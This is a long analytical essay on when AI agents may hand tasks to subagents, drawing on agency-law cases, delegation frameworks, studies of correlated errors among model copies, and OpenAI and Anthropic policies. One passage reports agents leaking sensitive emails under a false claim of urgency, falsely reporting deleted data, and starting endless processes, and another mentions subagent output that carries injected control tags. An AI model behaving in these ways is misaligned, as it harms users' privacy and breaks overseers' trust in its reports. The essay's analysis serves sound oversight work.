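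Desai and Riedl cite *Castillo v. Case Farms of Ohio* (1999), in which a federal court in Texas held that authority to recruit workers for a remote chicken-processing plant included implied authority to deal with their housing and transport. By analogy, an instruction to organise a two-day meeting would allow an agent to arrange hotel rooms that the user never mentioned. Whether the agent may have somebody else arrange them is a separate question, which Desai and Riedl do not raise when they describe Magentic-One, a Microsoft system in which an orchestrator manages specialised subagents.

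### Duties with nobody to punish

Cheong and colleagues doubt that the analogy goes very far. They argue that AI agents cannot meet an agent's four main duties of loyalty, disclosure, care and obedience, and they cite evidence for each. Much of it comes from Shapira and colleagues (2026), who documented AI agents disclosing 124 emails with sensitive personal data after someone other than the owner called a request urgent. Another agent told a researcher that it had deleted certain names, but they remained in its working context. A third started background processes with no end point, although it could describe the risk of doing so when asked in the abstract.

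They also cite Bai and colleagues (2026), who found that the amount of text a model processes on the same coding task can vary 30-fold between runs, and that models underestimate their own use. This amount determines the price. An agent that can't predict the cost of its own work probably can't predict the cost of ten subagents, so a user who agreed to the subagents in advance might not know how much they had agreed to spend.

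These failures are worrying, but they don't show that agency law doesn't apply to software. A disloyal or careless planner is still the user's agent, and agency law exists largely because people behave this way. The argument about deterrence is stronger. A human planner who secretly hands the venue negotiation to a freelancer risks her commission, her reputation and a lawsuit. An AI agent has no income, reputation or freedom to lose, so Cheong and colleagues conclude that liability cannot deter it. The legal standard for judging an agent's conduct afterwards becomes, for software, "a design specification" that somebody has to write beforehand.

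Cheong and colleagues favour placing liability with whoever can best manage the risk, but they explain that it is hard to tell who that is, because the firm that trained the model, the firm that hosts it, the developer who built the product and the user all influence the same program at once. They mention human subagents only in passing, noting that the law treats each link in a human chain as one principal and one agent. A chain of AI subagents is harder to separate into such pairs because the same developer may have shaped every link.

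### Which parts of agency law carry over

Kleinberger advises lawyers to ask whether X is Y's agent for the purpose of a specified consequence, rather than simply whether X is Y's agent. This advice is useful for software because the answer varies with the consequence.

Personal liability does not carry over to software, since there is nobody to sue or deter. Fiduciary duty doesn't either, although a company that runs the software may owe such a duty, and engineers may try to build something like loyalty into a model. A subagent also doesn't consent to its role. A freelancer can read the terms and decline, and she takes on duties to the user by accepting, but a subagent starts when another program calls it, and no duty arises from that.

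The rules for interpreting an instruction are much easier to apply to software. They concern what the user said and did and how a reasonable reader would understand it, so they can apply whether the reader is a human planner or a program. They need one adjustment. Actual authority depends partly on what the agent itself believes, and Kolt notes that it is difficult and controversial to say what an AI agent believes. A court or developer can still decide whether a reasonable person with the same instructions and information could have believed that the user agreed. If the user wrote that the guest list must stay private, a meeting agent that sends it to an outside agent has gone beyond what the user authorised, even though the software is not a legal agent.

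## Which tasks may an agent pass on without asking?

Courts mostly decide this by distinguishing ministerial (also called mechanical) tasks from discretionary ones, which require the judgement the principal chose the agent for. An agent can usually pass on ministerial tasks without asking, but needs the principal's authority to pass on discretionary ones. By this test, the meeting agent could hand over fairly little without asking, and even that is open to dispute when the helper is a language model.

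### How courts have drawn the line

Selling land is a standard example of discretionary work. The Wyoming Supreme Court (1933) noted that many authorities list it among the powers an agent ordinarily cannot delegate. In Nevada, *Estate of Greenberg v. Skurski* (1979) ordinarily required *express* authority to delegate any duty that involves personal discretion, skill or judgement, which is stricter than the Restatement's rule.

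But brokers also do much work that isn't selling. In a 1912 case before the Court of Civil Appeals of Texas, a broker's helper named Taylor had written to a man named Green about some land, saying that the broker was the agent for it. The court held that the rule on subagents did not apply because the letter took no skill or judgement. The rule also would not have applied if the broker had sent Taylor to tell Green in person, without authority to sell.

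The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court's *Commonwealth v. Harnden* (1837) is more useful for thinking about subagents, because it depended partly on supervision. Harvey Harnden was accused of auctioning church pews without the licence that Massachusetts required. He might have been assisting a licensed auctioneer, or he might have used the auctioneer's permission as a cover for his own sale. The court said that auctioneers cannot delegate the special trust that others place in them, but they may employ clerks and, during a long sale, let somebody else "use the hammer and make the outcry" under their immediate direction. They may also leave the room occasionally, but they can't appoint deputies to hold sales elsewhere. The trial judge had told the jury that the facts required a conviction, but the higher court ordered a new trial because the facts were consistent with either account.

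Making the outcry is not obviously mechanical, since the caller has to notice bids and judge when they have stopped, but the auctioneer's supervision seems to make up for this. By analogy, the meeting agent has a better case for using a subagent that reports back before anything happens than one that deals with the venue alone. An orchestrator that sees only a subagent's final result, as in *SemaClaw*, does not supervise it in the way the Massachusetts court had in mind.

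Ministerial work can still be important. *Berry et al. vs. Pennsylvania Fire Ins. Co* (Supreme Court of New Mexico, 1928) concerned the representations on which an insurer had issued a policy. The court held that an insurance agent may employ a solicitor, someone who canvasses for customers, and that the solicitor's ministerial acts bind the insurer.

Even signing a document can be mechanical. The Missouri Court of Appeals (1909) quoted a passage that lists signing a principal's name to a subscription agreement as an example of such work. In the Supreme Court of California's *Estate of Stephens* (2002), a blind man had told his daughter to sign his name to a deed that made her joint owner of his house, and she signed it in his absence. Her power of attorney did not let her give herself his property, but the court upheld the deed because he had already made the decision and she had only written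 his name. The court also described an earlier case, *Kadota Fig*, in which an agent telephoned a judge and asked him to sign the agent's name. According to a companion decision by the California Courts of Appeal (1946), the document was a surety company's bond and the signature was valid.

In *Stephens*, the daughter stood to gain from her signature. The court therefore presumed it invalid unless her side could show that her father had intended to sign by her hand. The evidence of his intent was overwhelming.

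### The meeting under California's four grounds

California's section 2349 permits delegation on four grounds, and the table applies them to five parts of the meeting as if the statute covered software. The fourth ground, special authorisation, is not met in any row because the user said nothing about helpers. One sentence from the user could change any of the answers. The last row assumes the dinner is somewhere that requires a licence to serve alcohol.

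| Task | Purely mechanical? | Agent cannot do it, but helper lawfully can? | Usage of the place? | May the agent pass it on without asking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format the guest list | Yes, if the agent fixes the layout and no entry needs interpreting | No, the agent can do it | Plausible for human planners, but unnecessary here | Yes |
| Rank the venues | Yes for "cheapest first"; no for "most suitable" | No, the agent can do it | Plausible for planners' assistants; unproved for AI agents | By price, yes. By suitability, probably only as advice, with the agent making the choice |
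| Negotiate the price | No, the helper decides what to offer and when to stop | No, if the venue answers email; arguable if it bargains only by telephone and the agent cannot speak | Unproved | No |
| Sign the venue contract | Yes, if the user has approved the final text; no, if the signer decides whether to accept it | No, if the venue accepts an electronic signature | Unproved | Only once the user has approved the text |
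| Serve wine at dinner | No, the server may have to decide whom to refuse | Yes, software can neither pour wine nor hold a licence, but a licensed caterer can do both | Plausible, since caterers do this work | Yes, to a licensed caterer, if the user's instruction covers wine at all |

The answer is least certain for ranking. Section 2349 limits when an agent may delegate "powers". A ranked list of venues doesn't commit the user to anything, so a subagent that produces one is arguably giving advice, which the agent can ignore. But if the agent simply books the top-ranked venue, the subagent has made the choice.

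For the wine, the second ground covers only what the agent can't do, so it would let a caterer serve but not decide how much of the budget to spend on drink. Often the caterer would be a business selling a dinner rather than a subagent. *Harnden* also suggests a limit on what the caterer may do. The Massachusetts licence depended on the auctioneer's own character, so lending it to somebody else would have defeated its purpose. If an alcohol licence works the same way, the caterer's staff may pour under supervision, but the caterer may not lend the licence to a stranger.

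*Stephens* is relevant when the helper signing for the user has an interest in the contract. Suppose the hotel group's booking agent offers to accept the contract for the user. If a court extended the presumption to this case, the hotel would have to show that the user had already agreed to the terms and that its software had only recorded the agreement.

### Clerical work involves choices

According to the table, the agent may pass on the guest list if no entry needs interpreting. A real list usually has a few that do. A language model asked to tidy it must decide where to put "van den Berg" in the alphabet, whether "Dr A. Osei" and "Ama Osei" are the same person, and whether a "+1" gets its own line. The user probably doesn't care about the alphabetical order, but the other two choices change the headcount and therefore the catering order.

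Courts faced this difficulty long before language models. In *Johnson v. State of California* (1968), the Supreme Court of California quoted an older opinion that every official act allows some discretion, "even if it involved only the driving of a nail". The state had placed a 16-year-old with Ina Mae Johnson, a foster parent. She alleged that he attacked her five days later, and that officials had known of his violent history but had not warned her. The law protected officials from liability for discretionary acts, and the state argued that a parole officer must use professional judgement in deciding how much to tell foster parents.

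The court thought the officer's task could plausibly count as either discretionary or ministerial, so it looked instead at the purpose of the distinction. The immunity exists to keep courts out of basic policy decisions. Whether to parole a boy is a basic policy decision, but what to tell the foster family is not, so the state had no immunity.

This method also suits agency law, although the result doesn't transfer. The rule against subdelegation protects the principal's choice of a particular agent, so a decision should count as discretionary if this user would reasonably care who makes it. By that standard, alphabetizing a guest list is mechanical, but deciding who counts as a guest may not be. A planner who decides what to tell a hotel about a guest's illness also uses discretion, even though the parole officer's similar decision counted as ministerial. An engineer who took a list of "ministerial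 acts" from cases about public officials would therefore give an AI agent too much freedom to delegate.

The agent can make the task more mechanical by specifying in the request how to treat surnames and telling the subagent to return doubtful entries unchanged. The legal category then depends on how the agent words the handoff, so "tidy this list" and "sort by the second column and change nothing else" could belong to different categories. The agent could also have an ordinary program do the sorting, in which case there is no re-delegation.

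### Whose usage?

It is hard to say what "the usage of the place" means for software. For a human planner in San Francisco, a court can hear evidence about what other planners there normally do. An AI agent that organises a meeting in San Francisco may run on servers elsewhere, and it belongs as much to the software trade as to event planning. Even if planners commonly leave research to assistants, a court could learn little from that about whether AI agents commonly leave it to other AI agents.

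If the relevant usage is that of AI products, their vendors largely create it. Claude Code starts subagents on its own when a task suits them, and a vendor could make such behaviour normal for millions of users with one update. Usage created this way is a weak basis for inferring consent. Courts use custom as evidence of what a principal probably expected, but a default setting that users haven't noticed isn't evidence of what they expect. Consent is easier to infer for programmers who watch their subagents in a panel and keep using the tool than for the person who asked for a meeting, who may never have seen such a panel.

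According to *Rohrbough v. United States Express Co* (1901), a known usage of trade, or necessity, can justify employing subagents, but only for ministerial acts. On that view, even a universal practice of using subagents would not permit the meeting agent to hand over the bargaining. California's statute lists usage separately from mechanical acts, so usage there could in principle cover discretionary work. But somebody would have to prove the usage, and in *Dingley* the court refused to assume one.

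### An agent that classifies its own tasks

If the user has said nothing about helpers, the agent must decide whether a task is ministerial. If it decides that the task is, it gives itself permission to pass the task on. Human agents do the same, but they can lose their commission if they get it wrong.

It is easy to misclassify a task because the wording of its description can hide the judgement involved. The same email could be described as "send the venue our figures", which sounds clerical, or "make the opening offer", which does not. Orchestrators routinely write short descriptions of subtasks, and these tend to leave out the judgement a task requires.

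A company that saves money whenever its agent sends work to a cheaper model has an interest in calling that work clerical. It would be reasonable to apply the presumption in *Stephens* and make the company show that the task was mechanical, rather than make the user prove that it wasn't. No court in these cases applied the presumption to software, and it would help only after the agent had passed the task on.

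Tomašev and colleagues point out that an AI agent may be able to do a task without knowing enough to judge whether other agents are capable or trustworthy. They suggest that such an agent may need to ask an external verifier to review the proposal and approve the transfer of permissions before it passes the task on. They designed this check for choosing helpers, but a verifier could also review the claim that a task is clerical. The verifier would be less useful if it ran on the same model as the agent, since the two might misread the task in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues similarly warn that too little diversity among helpers makes failures more likely to coincide.

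They also want agents to notice when a request is technically safe but ambiguous enough to justify checking with a person. This would catch some errors, but not those where the agent misses the ambiguity.

### Small steps that add up to a decision

In *McCann v Pow*, where the estate agents lost their commission, the second firm did little that seemed to require judgement. According to isurv, it received a description of the flat without the owner's name or telephone number and copied it out under its own name. When a buyer showed interest, an employee telephoned the first firm for the missing details and passed them on. Each of these acts is about as clerical as Taylor's letter in Texas, but the Court of Appeal refused to treat the second firm's role as ministerial. Lord Denning said that an estate agent's functions require "personal skill and competence".

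The two decisions come from different legal systems and may conflict, but a difference in their facts could explain them. Taylor's letter told Green who the broker was, so the broker could still handle the sale. In *McCann*, the second firm advertised the flat as if it were the agent. Together, copying, telephoning and passing on an address had come close to introducing a buyer, which is the service an owner pays an estate agent for.

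A chain of subagents could choose a venue in the same way. One removes every venue that charges more than $4,000 for the room, another removes those without a lift, and a third sorts the rest by distance from the station. A fourth asks each venue in turn whether it is available and fills in the booking form for the first that is. Every step follows a fixed rule, but the first rule has removed a $4,100 venue that includes lunch for 40 on both days. That venue would probably have been the best deal, but no step compared it with the one chosen.

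The discretion in this example lies in setting the cut-offs, so it belongs to whoever wrote them. If the orchestrator wrote them carefully and checks the result before booking, it has conducted the search much as an auctioneer conducts a sale while an assistant holds the hammer. If it wrote them with little thought and the booking follows automatically, it has given up the decision even though no helper received it, and a court that looked at each handoff separately would find nothing wrong.

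One of Tomašev and colleagues' own proposals, "contract-first decomposition", could make this more common. It allows an agent to delegate a task only if somebody can check the result precisely. If checking would be too subjective, costly or complex, the agent keeps splitting the task until the available checks work on each piece. This is a sensible way to protect quality, and it would catch a subagent that sorted the venues wrongly. But the pieces that are easiest to check are often those that require no judgement, so a discretionary task can end up as a set of ministerial ones.

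Whether a task is clerical also depends on when the decision is made. *Ne Casek v. City of Los Angeles* (1965), another case about public officials, observes that a discretionary activity has ministerial features once somebody has made the decision. Sending a form is clerical if the user or the agent has already chosen a venue, but if the form goes out automatically after a series of filters, sending it is itself the decision.

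### A test based on risk

Tomašev and colleagues instead sort tasks by eleven characteristics, four of which matter most for deciding whether an agent may pass a task on without asking. Criticality is how important the task is and how bad failure would be. Reversibility is how far one can undo the task's effects; they count drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as irreversible. Verifiability is how easy it is to check the outcome. Contextuality is how much background information the task needs and how sensitive that information is.

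One proposal would give agents standing permissions for routine tasks that have low criticality and are easy to reverse. For tasks that are critical and depend on sensitive context, an agent would get access only when it needs it and only while the task lasts, sometimes only after a human approves. The proposal covers access to data and tools, not a user's consent to delegation, but it can serve as a test of when an agent should ask.

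Under both tests, the agent should ask before passing on the negotiation of the venue's price. The legal test requires authority because the work is discretionary. The work is also risky, because a mistake could use up a fixed budget and the agent can't recall an offer after sending it. The agent can check the final price against the user's limit, but it has no good way to tell whether a better negotiator would have got a lower price. The helper also needs to know the limit, which the user would not want the venue to learn.

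Section 2349 and the DeepMind characteristics give different answers for the guest list if it includes allergies and access needs. Section 2349 lets the agent pass on the sorting because it is mechanical. By the DeepMind characteristics, the task is unimportant, reversible and easy to check, but it exposes health information about 40 people. Tomašev and colleagues say that tasks needing little context are easier to outsource to less trusted helpers, which implies that this one is harder. Their two permission rules don't quite settle the matter, because neither covers a task that is low in criticality but high in sensitivity. The agent could avoid the conflict by removing the health column before it hands over the list.

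This example shows a weakness in the legal test, which covers what the helper will decide but not what the helper will learn. Agency law does protect the user's information through a separate duty of confidentiality. But an agent that relied only on the ministerial–discretionary distinction could send the allergies to a stranger and believe it had permission. The distinction is also too strict about harmless judgement. The agent would have to ask before letting a subagent pick a quiet restaurant for the speakers' lunch, even if the user could cancel the table at no cost.

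The risk test has the opposite fault, because it gives little weight to why the user chose this agent. A draft of the welcome note in the printed programme, for example, is reversible and contains nothing private, and a dull one would do little harm, so the agent could treat the task as routine. But a user who chose a strong model for its writing might be annoyed to find that a cheaper one had written the note. Tomašev and colleagues partly address this with another characteristic, subjectivity, and say that highly subjective tasks typically need a person to specify what is wanted. That helps to get the note right, but it doesn't settle who may write it.

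The permission rules also don't specify when a task stops being low-stakes, so an agent that scores its own tasks has as much room for error as one that labels them ministerial.

A more basic difference is that permission in agency law comes from the principal, while Tomašev and colleagues would base standing permissions on facts about the agent, such as its reputation score, its safety certificates or the organisation it belongs to. A well-certified agent doing a harmless task could meet all these conditions without the user having agreed to anything. If the user had written "please do all of this yourself", the agent would have no permission to pass on even the seating labels.

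## Does it matter who or what receives the task?

The distinction between ministerial and discretionary work doesn't account for who does the work, which may matter to the user. A user might hardly notice if the agent used a copy of itself to compare venues, but object strongly if it gave the job to a stranger. Some legal rules reflect this difference by letting an agent pass work only to people inside its own business.

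In California, whether a factor may delegate a task depends largely on who receives it rather than on what kind of task it is. A factor is an agent who sells goods that the owner has entrusted to him. Under section 2368 of the Civil Code, reproduced by Public.Law, he may delegate his authority to a partner or a servant, but not to anyone "in an independent employment". The principal can restrict this power. The same section lets a factor sell on credit, which requires judgement about which buyers will pay. Since the power to delegate is not confined to mechanical acts, a factor's servant can apparently make that judgement too.

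The section gives no reason for the rule. One possible reason is that a servant works under the factor's orders and a partner shares the firm's liabilities, while an independent business has its own customers to please. The meeting agent is not a factor, and a copy of it can't be a servant because it is not a person. By analogy, though, the copy would be an insider, like a servant or partner, and a hotel group's booking agent would be an outsider.

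### What silence means

The D.C. Circuit's *United States Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2004) explains the reasons for such a line more fully, although it concerns a government agency. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required established local telephone companies to let new competitors use parts of their networks. Congress told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to decide which parts, considering whether competitors would be impaired without them. The FCC found provisionally that competitors throughout the country needed access to the switches serving homes and small businesses. Because conditions varied locally, it let state regulators make exceptions and gave them almost unlimited discretion over how to define a market. A company that disliked a state's decision could ask the FCC for a ruling, but had no assurance that it would respond.

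The court struck down this arrangement. It held that federal officials may subdelegate decisions to their subordinates unless there is evidence that Congress intended otherwise, but may not subdelegate to outside bodies, "private or sovereign", without affirmative evidence of authority. The FCC had argued that it could use the state regulators because the Act did not forbid it, but the court held that it did not gain that power from Congress's silence.

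Silence therefore permits delegation to insiders but not to outsiders. If the same presumption applied to the meeting, an instruction that didn't mention helpers would permit copies but not the hotel group's agent.

One of the court's reasons was that "lines of accountability may blur" when an outsider decides, whereas an agency that delegates to its own staff clearly remains responsible. Its other reason was that outsiders may not share the agency's aims. The accountability argument applies less directly to a private user because it is partly about democracy, although the user also needs to know whom to blame for a bad booking. The argument about aims applies in full, since the court described this "policy drift" as a risk in any principal-agent relationship.

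Outsiders may still contribute to a decision. An agency may make its approval depend on a relevant decision by someone else. For example, the managers of a national seashore gave vehicle permits only to drivers who also had one from a neighbouring town. An agency may also use outsiders to gather facts or give advice, as long as it does not "rubber-stamp" their recommendations. Under these rules, the meeting agent could ask a hotel group's agent which rooms are free and which it suggests, but would have to choose the rooms itself. The hotel group would still learn whatever the question revealed about the guests.

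In *When and Why Agencies Must Decide for Themselves*, Stephenson (2021), a former clerk to the judge who wrote the opinion, praises it for bringing order to confused case law but doubts that it fits all the earlier cases. In one of them, a federal board let actuaries qualify by passing a private society's exam. The court approved because the board supervised the whole process, even though the board neither designed the exam nor directly reviewed it. Stephenson also asks how anyone can tell when advice has become a decision. This would be at least as hard to tell with software, because an orchestrator that accepts 99 of an outside agent's 100 recommendations may have considered all of them carefully or none of them.

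The opinion gives no weight to expertise either. The FCC had argued mainly that state regulators knew their local markets better, just as a hotel group's agent knows its own rooms better than the meeting agent does. Stephenson suggests that some loss of accuracy may be worth accepting to stop agencies from avoiding hard decisions. The meeting agent should lose less accuracy, because it can ask its user for permission in one message, while an agency can't easily get a new statute.

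In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a different FCC scheme that relies on an outside administrator. The case concerned constitutional limits on delegation, so it does not settle what an agency may do when a statute is silent.

### Four recipients compared

The table covers cases where a company operates the meeting agent for the user. The last column lists possible defendants, whether or not they would lose.

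| Recipient | Who controls it? | Does data leave the operator? | Does it serve other interests? | Can the operator stop it? | Whom might the user sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the same model | The operator | No further than it already does for the first agent | No new ones | Yes | The operator |
| Different model, same operator | The operator, though another company may host the model | Yes, if another company hosts it | Possibly, if its developer trained it to follow different priorities | Yes | The operator, perhaps the host |
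| Outside agent | Another business | Yes | Yes, its owner's | Only by withdrawing access or money | The operator, perhaps the other business |
| Human contractor | The contractor, within the terms of the job | Yes, if the job requires any | Yes, their own | It can end the job, but the contractor remembers what they learned | The operator, perhaps the contractor |

A copy of an agent has the same controller and owner as the original, and it doesn't send the data anywhere new. This is the best argument for letting an agent start a copy without asking. But copies add cost. Anthropic's guide for developers warns that one prompt can grow into a tree of agents whose requests all count towards the bill. An operator can cap the depth of the tree, the number of subagents running at once and the total cost, and the guide's example stops a job when its estimated cost reaches $5. If the user pays for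 what the agent consumes, the agent can't reasonably treat the user's silence as permission to start unlimited copies.

A copy's output isn't automatically trustworthy either. Claude Code scans a subagent's final message for text that imitates the product's control tags, and neutralises that text before the main agent reads it. This is presumably because a subagent could pass on hostile instructions from a web page it has read.

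A different model under the same operator is harder to classify. A factor's servant counts as an insider even if he is inexperienced, and by the same reasoning a cheap model would too. The insider rule would therefore not protect a user who paid for a strong model and expected it to do the work. A model rented from another company is only partly an insider, because that company receives the data.

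Tomašev and colleagues divide an agent's options differently. It can do the task itself, use a subagent whose capabilities it fully knows, use another agent it has come to trust, or try a new one. They compare these options by expected cost and confidence. Those are good grounds for choosing a helper, but they don't show whether the user has agreed to it. A hotel agent that has handled 100 bookings well may be more reliable than a cheap subagent, but its owner still profits when the user pays more. Tomašev and colleagues also expect agents to increasingly act for people and organisations whose objectives the delegating agent does not know.

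### Is a copy merely the same agent?

A model's behaviour depends on both its weights, the numbers it learns in training, and its context, the text it is working from. A copy of an agent has the same weights but usually a different context, so it may behave differently. This weakens the argument that giving a task to a copy needs no permission because the copy is the same agent and no delegation has taken place.

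Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes a subagent as an "isolated Claude instance with its own context window". Most subagents start without the user's conversation. To keep research fast and inexpensive, two of the built-in ones, Explore and Plan, also start without the CLAUDE.md files, where users keep standing instructions. Both inherit the main conversation's permission rules, so a technical block on sending email would still apply to them. But if the user had written in a CLAUDE.md file that guests' names must stay out of web searches, neither subagent would receive that instruction unless the main agent repeated it.

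Context also affects what a copy notices. In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts, then had a model look for them. Song scored the reviews by F1, which rewards finding errors and penalises false alarms. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse, and a second review in that session scored 21.7%. This is modest evidence that fresh context helps, and it comes from a single-author preprint.

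The insider rule depends on who is responsible for a copy's work, not on whether the copy is the same agent. An FCC official may decide on the Commission's behalf because the Commission remains responsible for the decision. Similarly, an operator that takes responsibility for its copies has a good case for using them without asking the user, even though they differ from the original. It also has a duty to pass on the user's limits, which still apply when the user hasn't mentioned helpers.

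### Copies make the same mistakes

The shared weights matter most when one copy has to check another's work. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, tested this with Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. They showed language models the opening rounds of 250 games and asked which of two hint conventions each player used. They calculated how often three copies of a model would all misjudge the same player. When the transcript contained evidence about the player, one copy of Claude Opus 5.5 misjudged the player about 11% of the time. All three copies were wrong in 9% of cases, compared with the 0.15% expected if their errors were independent.

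Beaumaster and Schrater convert this into an effective number of independent observers:

*n* = ln(chance that all three are wrong) / ln(chance that one is wrong) = ln 0.090 / ln 0.115 ≈ 1.11

Three copies of Opus 5.5 counted as little more than one independent observer, whereas three fully independent observers would count as 3. Copies of GPT-5.4-mini, which each made more mistakes, counted as 1.64. Letting Opus 5.5 reason for much longer made almost no difference. Most of the overlap arose because some players were hard for any model to judge, and only part was specific to the model. The result comes from a card game, and the figure could be quite different for venue contracts.

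Shared errors make copies worse at checking one another, but when copies divide the work, shared errors make it less likely that something goes wrong. Suppose two copies are each wrong 20% of the time. If one checks the other, a mistake gets through only when both are wrong, which happens 4% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones. If one copy books the venue and the other books the hotel, the meeting suffers when either is wrong, which happens 36% of the time with independent errors and 20% with fully shared ones.

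Adding more copies doesn't help much if they all read the same source. In *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, Bara (2026) had a model extract evidence from synthetic documents and found a correlation of about 0.72 between the errors in repeated readings. When he combined reports from a single source as if they were independent, the combined estimate's stated range contained the true value in 94% of cases with one report, but only 26% with 32. Drawing the same number of reports from more sources removed the problem. If 32 copies read one venue's brochure and all recommend the venue, the meeting agent should be barely more confident than if only one had.

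Giving copies different roles has mixed results. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), agents in a homogeneous team acted as an advocate, a domain expert and a skeptic. The correlation between the skeptic's and the advocate's errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.98 across six datasets.

A different model is a better checker, but not a fully independent one. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, especially if they came from the same company. A strong meeting agent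 that checks the work of a cheaper model from its own developer may therefore overrate that work.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reused the 150 planted errors to compare pairs of reviews. Two fresh reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. The mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from using two different models. Song also could not verify some of the same-model records.

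So the helper that needs the least permission is often the least useful as a check. If the meeting agent wants a second opinion on the venue contract, a copy of itself would keep the document with the operator but would probably miss the same bad clause. A model hosted by another company might catch the clause, but that company would receive the document. The agent could avoid much of this conflict by first removing the guests' names and the user's budget, since a reviewer can find a bad cancellation clause without them.

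## What consent do developers' rules and products require?

AI developers publish documents describing how their models should behave, and they train the models with these documents in mind. Unlike agency law, the documents address software directly. A model deciding whether to start a subagent is also more likely to act on its training than on a statute such as California's Civil Code. OpenAI's document is called the Model Spec, and Anthropic's is a constitution for its model Claude.

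### OpenAI's rule on subagents

OpenAI added principles for agents to the Model Spec on 12 September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The company compared the model to a consultant working under an agreed scope. The model may act only where the user has agreed, explicitly or implicitly, to the actions, sub-goals and costs.

Under the 27 October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the scope defines which sub-goals the model may pursue, what it may spend or access, and when it must stop and ask. A scope can come with the product, as when a user has turned on automatic edits in a coding tool, or the model can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to book everything for a business trip to London through a saved travel account. Before booking anything, the model proposes a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit and asks the user to confirm.

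For some activities, implicit agreement is not enough. OpenAI prohibited "high-risk activities" unless an applicable instruction explicitly authorised them, and its examples were hacking, deception, resource acquisition, self-modification and "spawning sub-agents". Read literally, the rule would stop the meeting agent from starting even a copy of itself to compare venues, because the user said nothing about helpers. Agency law would be more lenient with a human planner, since a court might infer from the job that the planner may use an assistant for routine work.

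OpenAI didn't explain why it put subagents next to hacking, but another part of the document suggests a reason. It lists delegating to a subagent among the side effects a model should minimise, and notes that the subagent may cause side effects of its own. A user who agreed to let one agent spend money and send emails may not have agreed to let 20 agents do so.

Once a model has permission to delegate, it must ensure that its subagents, any third parties and their subagents all work under the same scope and follow later changes, including an order to stop. If the user lowers the budget, for example, a hotel group's booking agent should use the lower figure too. The meeting agent can send the new figure, but it has no obvious way to ensure that another company's software uses it.

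### Hiring, spending and acquiring resources

OpenAI's examples of high-risk activities do not include hiring a person, but the list is only illustrative, and hiring arguably counts as acquiring a resource. The reference to third parties suggests that OpenAI expected models to delegate outside their own system, and a third party could be a person. The rule therefore does not settle whether a model may hire someone. At a minimum, hiring has to fall within the agreed scope, and the fee counts as a side effect.

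A scope designed for software also works poorly for people. OpenAI required every scope to include a shutdown timer, after which the model stops acting until somebody confirms a new timer. A courier halfway across town with 40 badges won't stop automatically when a timer expires. The agent can write a deadline into the job and cancel it, but the courier will still want to be paid for the journey.

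The rules on spending are clearer. OpenAI suggested recording each scope in a structured form with fields for the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost, so that the platform could check and enforce them. The model had to keep to these limits even if exceeding them seemed to benefit the user. If a better result needed a broader scope, the model had to ask.

OpenAI also barred models from accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources as a goal in itself. Booking a venue for the user clearly doesn't break this rule. Renting servers to run more subagents is less clear, although it could be justified as a means to the user's end. Even then, it would need explicit authorisation if it counted as resource acquisition.

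The explicit ban on unauthorised subagents comes from the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, and OpenAI may have reworded it since. The release notes for the next two updates, in December 2025 and August 2026, mention no change to the rules for agents, but the version published on 29 October 2026 reorganised the whole document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models increasingly need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address.

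The updated Model Spec keeps the London example, with the same $4,000 and 24 hours, and the rule that the model may not exceed its limits for the user's own good, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports clearer guidance on authorisation. OpenAI also moved the control of side effects from "root" level, which nobody can override, to "user" level, which a user can override explicitly, as thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. This could loosen the rules. Thezvi regrets the move but passes on an AI model's assessment that it changes little in practice, given what users could already do.

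The Model Spec does not guarantee how a model will behave. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI describes it as partly a target, usually set up to three months ahead of current models, and notes that training can accidentally teach behaviour that conflicts with it. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models did not yet fully reflect the October 2026 version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. A user who wants no subagents should therefore not rely on the Model Spec alone.

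### Anthropic's reliance on judgement

Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026. It describes the document as a crucial part of training that directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but warns that Claude's outputs might not always match it. Anthropic explains its intentions and reasons at length because it thinks doing so is more likely to produce good values than giving instructions without reasons. Thezvi contrasts Anthropic's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action.

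A rule that names subagents is easy to test, because an instruction either authorised them or didn't. But the rule applies equally to one harmless copy of the agent and a swarm of 200. A model that relies on judgement can distinguish between these cases, and might treat hiring a freelancer who would learn the user's top price as a bigger step than either. However, the user can't easily predict what such a model will do, or show afterwards that it did something wrong.

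Anthropic wrote the constitution for its mainline, general-access models, and it doesn't fully fit some of the company's specialised models. This could matter if an orchestrator handed work to one of those models, because the user would probably assume that the same principles applied throughout.

Anthropic also has a usage policy for its customers, which it updated with effect from 12 November 2026. According to Clubic's *Claude ne veut plus que vous lui parliez mal*, when Claude makes recommendations that affect somebody's health or finances, a qualified human must be able to review them and the person affected must know that AI was involved. These requirements concern the content of advice, and they don't require the human to approve it. A customer could meet both while its agent hired a courier without asking anybody.

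### How products ask for permission

A user's consent depends at least as much on settings and prompts as on these documents. OpenAI lets developers enable subagents with a single setting in their request. The first agent may then start a tree of subagents, which share its model and tools. If the meeting agent ran on this system, the developer would have authorised the subagents in advance, and the user might never see the setting.

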